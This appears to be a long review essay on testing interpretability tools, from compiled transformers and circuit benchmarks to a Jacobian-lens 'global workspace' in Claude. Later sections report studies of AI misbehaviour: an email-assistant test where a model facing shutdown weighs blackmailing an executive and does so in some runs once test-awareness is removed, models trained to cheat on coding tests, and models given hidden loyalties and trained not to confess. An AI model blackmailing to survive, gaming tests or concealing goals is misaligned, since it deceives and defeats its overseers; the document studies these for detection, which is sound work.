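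The other methods had similar problems. Some transistors switched on more often when the last pixel on the screen had a certain brightness, as some brain cells respond to certain images. Jonas and Kording show five of these transistors, none of which is directly involved in setting the brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms that looked like brain waves but were by-products of the computation.

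Another method tests whether past activity in one region helps predict activity in another. It correctly detected that the chip's registers influence its accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. In Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns. Some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. This was a success, but they recognised the patterns by comparing them with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, and nobody has a list of known signals like that for a brain or a language model.

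None of the methods produced the description that engineering students learn, with its registers, adder and instruction cycle. Jonas and Kording applied each method in a fairly simple form, and they warn against generalising from processors to brains. Still, they see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains, which are far more complicated.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

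A microprocessor has little in common with a transformer, and many interpretability tools work only on transformers. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) therefore presents a compiler that converts a short program into the weights of a transformer.

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in its input, and its layers read from these lists and add to them. Attention layers move information between positions. The layers between them, called MLPs, compute something new at each position separately. Programmers write for Tracr in RASP, a small language with one kind of operation for each kind of layer. This RASP program calculates what share of the letters so far are x:

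```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each x with 1 and every other letter with 0, so the text "x a c x" gets the marks 1, 0, 0, 1. The second line selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third line averages the marks at the selected positions. In the compiled network, the selection becomes an attention pattern. Each row below shows how much weight one position gives to itself and the others.

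| Position | Weight on x (mark 1) | Weight on a (mark 0) | Weight on c (mark 0) | Weight on x (mark 1) | Share of x so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second: a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Third: c | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Fourth: x | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

To compile the program, Tracr first builds a graph of its operations and works out every value that each variable could take. It then translates each operation into an MLP or an attention block, assigns the blocks to layers so that each comes after the blocks it depends on, and reserves separate places in the lists for each variable. Finally, it writes out the weights.

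For this program, each position has a list of 14 numbers. Twelve describe the input, such as the letter there and its place in the text. The other two hold the mark and the share. The first MLP writes the marks, and the second attention layer writes the shares. The first attention layer and the last MLP do nothing.

The attention layer has to produce the fractions in the table from its weights. It gives every position *j* a score *s<sub>j</sub>* and converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1:

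$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Tracr arranges the weights so that a selected position scores 100 and any other scores 0. A special marker at the start of the text scores 50, so it gets the attention only if the program has selected nothing else. At the letter "a", two positions score 100, and each receives

$$\frac{e^{100}}{2e^{100} + e^{50} + 2} \approx \frac{1}{2}$$

which is correct to more than 20 decimal places. Another set of weights multiplies the marks by these fractions and writes the total in the place reserved for the share.

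Researchers know what every number in the network means, so they can check whether a tool's results are correct. For instance, a tool is wrong if it assigns an important role to the first attention layer.

But compiled networks are unusually tidy, and a tool may succeed on them only because of this. Lindner and colleagues therefore consider success on a compiled network a minimum requirement. They add that some tools might rely on features that only real networks have, so a poor result on a compiled network could also be misleading.

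They also tried to make the networks more realistic by training them to compress their lists into fewer numbers. The program for counting x's worked about as well with 6 numbers as with 14. A program for sorting numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate after compression, but the outputs of its layers no longer closely matched the original. The compiled network had a separate place for each position a number might move to, while the compressed one seemed to store the position as a single quantity. A little training had changed how the network did the task while barely changing its answers, so the program no longer described exactly how the network worked.

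### Known circuits in more natural weights

A circuit is the set of parts and connections in a network that produces a particular behaviour. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) aimed to provide networks that have known circuits but whose weights look as if they came from ordinary training. A compiled network, by contrast, has mostly zero weights and uses only a small part of its capacity.

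Gupta and colleagues compared the weights in one layer of the compiled network for the program that counts x's with those of a network trained on the same task in the usual way. They used a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, which is 0 when the distributions are identical. The difference was 6.87 for the compiled network and 0.16 for a network trained by their own method.

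Their method trains a new network to imitate the compiled one's internal workings as well as its answers. It uses the same kind of transplant as He and Wu's test. For example, the text "c x a a" has the marks 0, 1, 0, 0. If the researchers put these marks into the compiled network while it processes "x a c x", it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. They choose a component of the new network to hold the marks and make the same transplant there. If the new network's output differs from the compiled network's, training adjusts the new network's weights.

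An earlier version of the method stopped here, and components outside the intended circuit often still affected the network's answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore also transplant activity into those components and penalise the network if its answer changes. A third penalty applies to wrong answers when there is no transplant.

They produced 86 networks, 85 of them based on compiled programs. The last performs a task called indirect object identification, which means completing a sentence such as "After Ann and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to" with the name "Ann". They then tested five versions of circuit-finding tools on 16 of the networks:

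- ACDC works backwards from the output and removes each connection whose loss makes little difference.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once. A slower version, EAP-IG, averages several estimates.
- Subnetwork probing learns which parts it can switch off. One version switches off components and the other switches off connections.

Each tool's score was the probability that it would rank a random connection from the true circuit above a random connection outside it, so guessing would score 0.5. ACDC and EAP-IG scored highest, with no statistically significant difference between them. If ACDC and plain EAP were each scored on a randomly chosen network, ACDC would have about a 91% chance of scoring higher. Its chance against the component version of subnetwork probing would be about 74%.

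ACDC's developers had earlier found little difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing, but they relied largely on circuits that people had worked out by hand. Gupta and colleagues checked one of these, the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2, a small language model. Some components outside the accepted circuit affected the model's answer more than some components inside it. A tool that found the true circuit could therefore score lower because its result differed from the human version.

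Gupta and colleagues argue that a tool that fails on their small networks will not give accurate results on large language models, which are a harder case. Their own results suggest that plain EAP is an exception. It relies on gradients, which were unusually small in their networks, perhaps because they had trained the networks until the transplants worked every time. EAP's poor scores may therefore be partly a side effect of how they made the test. A failure is better evidence against a tool when its cause would also be present in an ordinary network.

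The known circuits are not perfect either. When Gupta and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activity, the network that counts x's almost never came within 0.05 of its correct output. It came within 0.25 about 84% of the time, but 0.25 is a large error for a share between 0 and 1. They explain that changing so many components at once can push a network into states it doesn't normally enter. *CircuitKIT* (2026) warns that, in tests of any proposed circuit, the choice between replacing the rest of the network with zeros, averages or activity from another input can reverse the ranking of the tools.

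Two newer tools have been competitive with ACDC, EAP and subnetwork probing on networks of this kind. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to recognise circuits, using 25 examples with known answers. Its median score on 16 held-out examples was 0.946. They fitted a second tool to each network separately, without using the known answers, and its median score was 0.950.

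The first tool was trained only on networks made with Gupta and colleagues' training method, so it may have picked up traces of that method that ordinary networks lack. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to networks made with that method. They know of no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer, so nobody can yet train or score the tool on one.

### Circuit finders on language models

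In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested interpretability tools on four language models with up to 8 billion weights and on another network they trained, which has a known circuit for indirect object identification.

For the language models, they had to use an indirect measure. They kept a proposed circuit, replaced the activity everywhere else with activity from a different input, and measured how much of the model's original behaviour remained. They repeated this for circuits of ten sizes and calculated the average gap between the circuit and the full model, so a lower number is better. These are some of their results for indirect object identification:

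| Tool | Known circuit: score (higher is better) | GPT-2: gap (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5: gap (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Testing every connection exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

EAP did much better here than its results on Gupta and colleagues' networks would suggest. The most surprising result came from the tool that tests every connection exactly, which had the smallest gap on GPT-2 but did worse than random choice on the known circuit. Anyone who had rejected it for that failure would have discarded the best tool for GPT-2, at least by this measure.

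Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. The exact method is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. It also tests each connection separately, which can go wrong when two connections carry the same information, as in He and Wu's two-route models. The comparison is limited because it included only one network with a known circuit. A small gap also does not prove that a circuit is the true one, since several circuits may reproduce the same behaviour.

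In a second set of tests, the tools had to find where a model represents a particular quantity, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The researchers transplanted the part that a tool had identified and counted how often the model's answer changed as predicted. In the language model Gemma-2, a method that learns from examples of the quantity succeeded 79% of the time on average, compared with 56% for choosing from the model's individual units.

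Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a network's activity into many features, scored 48%. Across the tasks, their features were no better than individual units.

All the tools performed at about chance when researchers used them to look for the "carry the one" step in Gemma-2's two-digit addition. Either the tools missed the step or the model does not add the way children learn at school. Researchers could tell which explanation was right if they knew how the network added.

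Trained networks can also contain parts that no textbook version of an algorithm includes. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) examined small transformers trained on a task that requires two linked lookups. In one transformer, the circuit contained the four units that the standard account of the task predicts, plus three others. Without those three, the circuit's accuracy fell from 0.922 to 0.594. A network compiled from the standard account would not contain the extra units, so testing a tool on it would not show whether the tool can find them. According to the paper, existing automatic tools that work at the level of whole attention heads would miss them.

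### Planted behaviours

Researchers can plant a behaviour in a known place in an ordinary language model instead of building a whole network with known workings. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) describes a way to do this. Researchers attach a small set of extra units to a trained model and then train it further. During this training, examples of the chosen behaviour can change only some of the extra units, while all other examples can change any of them.

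Any circuit for the behaviour should lie within the restricted group of units, and the researchers check this by switching the group off. They do not know which units in the group produce the behaviour, and some may suppress it. A tool can therefore pass the test while being wrong about individual units in the group, but the circuit it has to find is inside a real language model.

Other tests plant a behaviour in a network without controlling where in the network it is. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave versions of the 70-billion-weight language model Llama 3.3 one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country.

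The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. This produced 56 models, and even after this training, each still showed its behaviour more than the original Llama did.

A second language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the investigator. It could chat with the target and use one extra tool at a time, and then it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right. With chat alone, 35.5% of attempts succeeded.

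The most useful tools did not look inside the network. The best one had another language model write many varied passages for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. It raised the success rate to 58.0%.

Tools that read or alter the network's internal activity helped less. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, these tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models that had learned from conversations, success stayed at about 34%. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

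These figures depend on the investigator as well as the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence that the investigator failed to use, either because it rarely called the tool or because it could not pick out the useful part of the output. A more capable investigator might get more from the same tools.

The effect of the training method on a tool's success is harder to dismiss. Szablewski and colleagues found a similar effect in much smaller models with harmless quirks. In both studies, researchers chose the behaviour and deliberately trained the model to show it. If a tool's success depends on which of two training methods they used, its success rate on these planted behaviours is a poor estimate of how well it would work on behaviours that arose by accident.

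### Sceptics of mechanistic interpretability

Most of these tools belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this attempt will probably fail. It argues mainly that neural networks are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to understand would have to leave out nearly everything. Much of what it left out would concern unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

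The essay also cites earlier results in interpretability. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months studying one ability of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and found a group of components that became less effective when the task's format changed slightly. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a network, barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and Google DeepMind made work on them a lower priority in March 2025.

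Mueller and colleagues agree about sparse autoencoders but not about the field as a whole. They conclude that there has been "real progress", because their tests clearly separate better tools from worse ones and the best tools do far better than random choice. Their evidence supports this for particular tasks in models much smaller than today's leading ones, so it does not rebut the argument about size.

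That argument is most convincing as an objection to explaining an entire model. Someone who wants to know whether a model is secretly loyal to a country may not need to explain anything else about it. Even then, a circuit that accounts for every test input could leave out a part that matters only in rare situations.

The microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied has an explanation short enough to teach to undergraduates, but the methods they tried didn't reveal it. So when a tool finds no clear mechanism in a language model, the mechanism may be too complicated to describe, or the tool may be bad.

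Lindner and colleagues compare interpretability research to designing a microscope lens without being able to test it on a familiar object. On this view, some of the disappointments came from a lack of good tests. The saliency maps failed one such test, in which researchers knew that the random layers had learned nothing.

AI Frontiers recommends studying patterns of activity across many units and changing a model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening those patterns. These methods also need testing on known cases. *AuditBench* included two tools that add such a pattern to a model's activity. The tool that added a pattern associated with honesty reduced the investigator's success from 35.5% to 22.3%, while the one that added a pattern associated with confessing was one of the two best tools that worked on the network's internal activity.

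## Looking for designers' modules inside trained networks

Researchers have used interpretability tools to search language models for parts like those in hand-built architectures, such as separate modules and a global workspace. If training tends to produce the parts that designers wrote, findings about those parts are more likely to apply to trained networks. In two simpler cases, the search for a good solution produced something other than what designers had written.

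### Robots that loop towards a light

Valentino Braitenberg's 1984 book *Vehicles* describes a robot with two light sensors and two wheels. Each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, so a light on the left speeds up the right wheel and turns the robot towards the light. In *Embodied Evolution*, Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002) let real robots evolve their own way of reaching a light.

Eight small robots shared a pen with a lamp in the middle. A tiny neural network set the speed of each robot's two motors. Its only varying input was 1 if the left light sensor received more light than the right and 0 otherwise. The network had four weights, each a whole number from −8 to 7, which allows 16<sup>4</sup> = 65,536 different controllers. The more often a robot reached the lamp, the more often it broadcast slightly mutated copies of its weights, and less successful robots nearby were more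 likely to accept them.

In many runs, the robots ended up looping, always turning in the same direction and changing the tightness of the curve depending on which sensor received more light. A few approached the lamp entirely in reverse. The evolved robots reached the lamp somewhat more often than those using the best hand-tuned version of Braitenberg's design. With six runs of each, a statistical test gave 93.5% confidence in this advantage, just short of the conventional 95%.

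Looping suited the hardware, although it looks inefficient. The robots read their sensors infrequently, so a fast robot on a direct path could travel too far before correcting its course and miss the lamp. The hand-designed robots therefore had to drive below full speed, while looping robots could go faster.

Looping may also have been easier for evolution to find. Watson and colleagues listed this as one of several untested explanations. Lehman and colleagues later wrote that analysis had confirmed it, and that Braitenberg's solution takes up only a tiny part of the search space.

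Of the 65,536 controllers, 45,800 turn the robot in the same direction whichever sensor is brighter. Only 6,580 turn it left when the left sensor is brighter and right otherwise, as Braitenberg's design requires, and many of those drive it backwards. Random changes are much more likely to produce a controller from the larger group, although many in that group never reach the lamp.

*Embodiment Enables Non-Predictive Ways of Coping with Self-Caused Sensory Stimuli* describes a 2022 simulation in which reversing also evolved. The fittest controller drove backwards whenever it could not see the light, since the light then had to be behind it. Anyone searching these robots for Braitenberg's crossed connections would have been looking for the wrong mechanism.

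### Adding numbers on a circle

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a small transformer that had learned to add numbers modulo 113, which means dividing the sum by 113 and keeping the remainder. The network used trigonometry to do this, although a programmer would write it in one line.

It treated each number as an angle, much like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is 2 o'clock. The remainder of 9 + 5 after division by 12 is indeed 2. A network has no instruction for finding a remainder, but it can get the same effect by multiplying and adding sines and cosines:

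$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers to add, and *w* sets how far around the circle each step of 1 goes. The network then gave every possible answer *c* a score based on cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is 1 when *c* is correct. If 113 steps make one turn, the answers on either side of the correct one score 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from 1. The network therefore added the scores from several values of *w*, since only the correct answer scores 1 on all of them.

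In 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed that small changes to a network's design could make it learn a different method, which averages two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. Some networks used several methods in parallel. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that three general-purpose language models also represented numbers partly as angles and added them by a kind of rotation.

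In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described carrying the one, as a person would have designed it to do. It had probably learned that method from text.

### Separate neurons for language and reasoning

Large language models do many more kinds of task than these networks, and might benefit more from dividing up the work. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks. Eight tasks concerned language, 20 formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine physical reasoning and nine social reasoning. In humans, a different brain network supports each of these four domains.

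To find the neurons that mattered for a task, they used attribution patching. It begins with two inputs that differ slightly but have different correct answers, such as "The keys on the table" (followed by "are") and "The key on the table" (followed by "is"). The researchers run both through the model and record the activity of every neuron in its MLP layers. They then calculate

$$\text{score} = (z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{alternative}}) \times g$$

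where *z* is the neuron's activity and *g* is how much a small increase in it would raise the model's preference for the original answer over the alternative. Suppose a neuron's activity is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and each extra unit raises the preference for "are" by 0.2. Its score is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron that reacts strongly to the plural but has no effect on the answer scores 0.

The score estimates the effect of replacing the neuron's activity with its value from the other input. It is approximate because it assumes that the effect is proportional to the change in activity, but it is fast enough to compute for millions of neurons.

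For each task, Han and colleagues listed the top 0.1% of neurons, about 1,300 to 2,500 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of neurons on both divided by the number on at least one. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Two lists of 2,000 neurons would share about 457 neurons at the first average and about 117 at the second.

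The separation is clear but far from complete. If the two lists were random samples from a model with two million neurons, they would have only about two neurons in common. Tasks in different domains therefore also share many neurons.

Next, the researchers tested whether these neurons affected the answers. They took the neurons listed for one task and, during a second task, replaced their activity with the values those neurons would have had on the alternative version of the second task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not.

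This replacement removes information and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In one model, Qwen2.5-32B, the researchers also set the neurons to their average activity, which is closer to an ordinary lesion, and the losses were much smaller.

| Source of the neurons | Alternative values: loss on same domain | Alternative values: loss on other domains | Average values: loss on same domain | Average values: loss on other domains |
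|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 points | 0.4 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 0.6 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

With these neurons set to average values, the model lost less than two points on physical and social reasoning. Either the rest of the network can do most of this reasoning without them, or it makes up for their loss through self-repair. Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind observed self-repair in 2023, when they removed one attention layer from a language model and another layer partly compensated.

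Other results in the study also count against sharply separate modules. When Han and colleagues included the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, the ratio of overlap within domains to overlap across them fell from 4.3 to 1.4. Across the six models, the difference in accuracy losses was not statistically significant for social reasoning. Seven of the nine physical tasks also shared one prompt format, which may have increased their overlap, though the researchers found that similar wording explained only part of the pattern.

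The researchers also ran the analysis on GPT-2, a model from 2019 with 124 million weights. GPT-2 did well on the language tasks but usually gave the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem. Its neurons showed a weaker division, which nearly disappeared when the researchers left out the language tasks. They conclude that the division depends on the model's ability to solve the tasks.

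That conclusion is plausible, but GPT-2 is at least 190 times smaller than the other models. Also, attribution patching identifies neurons that help a model tell two versions of a problem apart, so it will identify few in a model that cannot tell them apart, however that model is organised.

Soar and ACT-R have separate modules for functions such as storing facts, choosing actions and moving, and they use the same modules for every subject, so their modules do not match the four domains. An ACT-R agent would retrieve a fact about grammar and a fact about falling objects from the same declarative memory. The Common Model of Cognition has no language module, so a distinct group of language neurons is, if anything, evidence against it. The Common Model does predict that facts and skills are stored separately, but the experiment did not test whether language models store them that way.

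Han and colleagues suggest that separate neurons keep different computations from interfering with each other. Brains might also separate functions to save energy, but training did not penalise these models for having more active neurons. If Han and colleagues are right, the separation comes from the variety of the tasks, and other networks trained on varied tasks should show it too.

### The Jacobian lens

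In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported finding something like a global workspace in Claude, although nobody had built one into it as LIDA's programmers did with their shared store. They looked for it with a new tool called the Jacobian lens, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The lens starts from the idea that people can usually put their conscious thoughts into words. It therefore looks for internal activity that makes the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. The researchers took the list of numbers, *h*, that the model holds at a given layer and position, and calculated how a slight change in each number would change the numbers at the final layer, at the same position and at every later one. They then averaged the results over 1,000 texts:

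$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}, \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here *ℓ* is the layer, and *t* and *t′* are positions in the text. To read the model's activity, the researchers multiply it by this table of averages, then convert the result into word scores the same way the model converts its final layer. The output is a ranked list of words.

The averaging matters because activity can promote a word in one text for reasons specific to that text. Activity that promotes the word across many texts is more likely to represent something the model could report if asked. The researchers call the patterns they find this way the J-space.

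Researchers can also use the lens to change the model's activity. Suppose the activity contains 5 units of the pattern for "spider" and 1 unit of the pattern for "ant". A swap changes these to 1 and 5 and leaves the rest of the activity unchanged.

### Swapping and removing concepts

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the J-space had five properties that psychologists associate with conscious access. The first is that the model can report what the J-space contains. When they asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "soccer" appeared in the lens just before the model named it. After they replaced "soccer" with "rugby", the model said "rugby". Some link to speech was inevitable because the researchers had chosen the patterns for their effect on words, but the other four properties followed less directly from how the lens works.

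The second property is control. The model was told to work out 3² − 2 in its head while it copied out a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven", although neither appeared in the copied text. A concept appeared most often when the model was told to think about it, less often when it was told to ignore it, and least often when it was given no instruction.

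The third is a role in reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider and then recall that spiders have eight legs. Swapping "spider" for "ant" inside the model changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a hidden step like this, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

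The "ant" pattern might have worked only because it already contained some of the pattern for "6". But swapping the hidden step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer did, which suggests the model first represented the animal and then used it to find the number.

In a further test, the researchers identified the hidden step without using the lens and split its pattern into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part made up only about 10 to 15% of the pattern, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers kept the change from spreading into the J-space. This is some of the paper's strongest evidence that activity in the J-space helps produce the answer and doesn't just reflect activity elsewhere.

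The fourth property is that many processes can use the same contents. A single swap of "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may represent them badly.

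The last property is selectivity, meaning that routine processing does not need the workspace. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French".

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
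| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language | Yes | Yes |

The model also tracks how many characters a line contains, to break lines in the right place. Numbers appeared in the lens when the researchers asked for the count, but not while the model was tracking it for line breaks. Swapping the numbers changed the stated count from 46 to 65 but did not change the line breaks.

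In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-space patterns at every position, across a range of layers. They spared words the model was about to say, to avoid simply blocking its answers. With the heaviest removal, accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell almost to zero. The model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage. Performance in mathematics fell less when the model wrote out its working, probably because it didn't have to hold the intermediate results internally.

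The J-space also had some of the structure that the theory describes. Its contents became meaningful about a third of the way through the network and turned into predictions of the next word near the end. The J-space accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. Certain attention heads specialised in copying its contents from one position to another. When the researchers switched off the top 1% of these heads, the model's success rate at reporting a concept they had planted in its activity fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of other heads did not reduce the success rate.

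### Dehaene and Naccache's assessment

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the version of global workspace theory that describes how the brain might implement a workspace. Their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), calls the finding a landmark. They see close parallels between Claude's workspace and the human one: its contents can be reported, its capacity is limited, it is widely connected, and it is used in deliberate reasoning but not routine processing. They are especially struck that the workspace emerged from training.

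They also describe several differences. When a person becomes aware of something, brain activity suddenly rises and spreads widely, which they call ignition. An early draft of the Anthropic paper had no good evidence of ignition in the model, so they suggested testing the model on ambiguous inputs.

Gurnee and colleagues blended a model's internal codes for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In the early layers, the activity changed smoothly as the blend shifted from one country to the other. From about 38% of the way through the network, the activity settled near the pattern for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as a sign of an all-or-none transition, though they say it is unclear whether the model's limits resemble people's.

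They also questioned the J-space's capacity. It held about 25 active patterns at once, while most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. But many of the patterns were related words for the same idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of them at a time, and only one or two in any single layer.

Other differences are harder to reduce. The theory predicts that the brain has dedicated workspace neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space uses the same units as the rest of Claude's processing. Brain activity can circulate and sustain itself, but a transformer passes information through its layers in one direction and can feed it back only by writing words and then reading them. Claude also lacks a body, and conversations do not change its weights, so Dehaene and Naccache doubt that it has a continuous sense of self.

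Other proposed tests are based on experiments with people. For example, people need to be conscious of a signal to learn that it predicts something after a delay. In the corresponding test, the first word of a sequence determines the last, with a varying number of unrelated words in between. In preliminary results, removing the J-space made Claude worse at predicting the last word when other words came between the two, but not when they were adjacent.

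The commentary is well informed but not fully independent. Anthropic invited it, the commentators discussed drafts with the research team, and the results support a theory the commentators helped create. Dehaene also acknowledges using Claude Opus 4.8 for help with the first draft.

Many philosophers would object that none of these experiments shows whether Claude feels anything. Dehaene and Naccache expect this objection and reply that the question of subjective experience will dissolve once scientists understand how conscious information is processed. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that question. In *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, Anthropic says the results do not show whether Claude feels anything.

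In one experiment, removing J-space patterns made Claude's descriptions of its own experience flatter and more mechanical. It also did this to Claude's descriptions of an imagined person opening a letter. The J-space seems to support writing about experience in general, so the change in Claude's self-descriptions is poor evidence that it was reporting experiences of its own.

### Detecting unspoken reasoning

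The lens can show concepts that a model does not mention. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to a test in which Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down. As the model read the emails, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", and then "threat" and "survival". It also showed "fake" and "fictional".

Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. After the researchers removed the patterns for words such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Recognising the test was therefore one cause of its good behaviour, but there were others, because the model still did not attempt blackmail in 93% of runs. AISI could not separate these causes when it compared newer Claude models with Mythos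 5.

The lens also detected problems that researchers had deliberately trained into models. One such model, from the earlier Anthropic study, had learned to cheat on programming tests and then misbehaved more widely. When it began answering ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", which almost never appeared for a normal model. These words already appeared after the model was trained on documents about cheating, before any reinforcement learning. They did not appear when the request had nothing to do with code.

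These words need interpreting. "Fake" appeared when Sonnet 4.5 recognised an invented scenario, and also when the cheating model began an innocent programming task. An alarm triggered by "fake" could not distinguish a model that had noticed a test from one that was about to deceive somebody. The lens is also mostly limited to concepts that correspond to a single token, the word or word fragment that a model handles as one unit.

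### Training what a model would say

The workspace account also led to a new training method. If a model reasons with the same patterns it uses to report its thoughts, changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts in that situation, even if nobody asks it to say anything.

To test this, Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 begin 10,000 tasks from the environments Anthropic uses for reinforcement learning. They stopped each task at a random point and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model answered with the help of principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. The researchers then removed the principles and trained the model to give the same answer, but did not train it on how to continue the task.

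The model behaved better on uninterrupted tasks after this training. Words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in its J-space, and removing the patterns for those words undid most of the improvement. This supports the claim that the J-space influences behaviour, because the researchers had trained only the model's answers to questions that were not in the final test.

### Prediction or label

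Gurnee and colleagues used global workspace theory to decide what to look for in a transformer, although the theory did not predict that a transformer would develop a workspace. They say this was not obvious, because the theory relies on interacting brain regions and circulating activity that transformers lack. They selected patterns for one property, the ability to influence speech, and then tested them for other properties that might have been absent. The training experiment also tested a prediction, which proved correct.

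Drew McDermott's test is to replace an impressive name with a meaningless one. If the researchers had called the J-space "G1073", swapping "spider" for "ant" would still have changed the answer from 8 to 6. Calling it a "global workspace" adds the claim that these results belong together for the reasons global workspace theory gives. That claim has less support, because the researchers did not find the separate specialised processors that are supposed to compete for the workspace.

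Hand-built architectures deserve less credit than the psychological theory. Programmers turned the theory into a working agent, LIDA, but the experiments on Claude did not depend on LIDA's codelets or coalitions, and nobody has found equivalents of them in a language model. Han and colleagues also took their four domains from brain research, not from Soar or ACT-R. The evidence so far suggests that training can produce some of the broad functions that theorists described, but the mechanisms programmers wrote to provide those functions have mostly not reappeared.

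This kind of resemblance is a good reason to test a trained network, but it does not show that the network has the designed system's safety guarantees. In Soar, a substate's motor commands must pass through the top state, where a rule can check each one. Claude's decisions don't have to pass through the J-space. Claude continued a Spanish passage without using the J-space's record of the language, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that sufficiently practised misbehaviour might bypass the J-space too.

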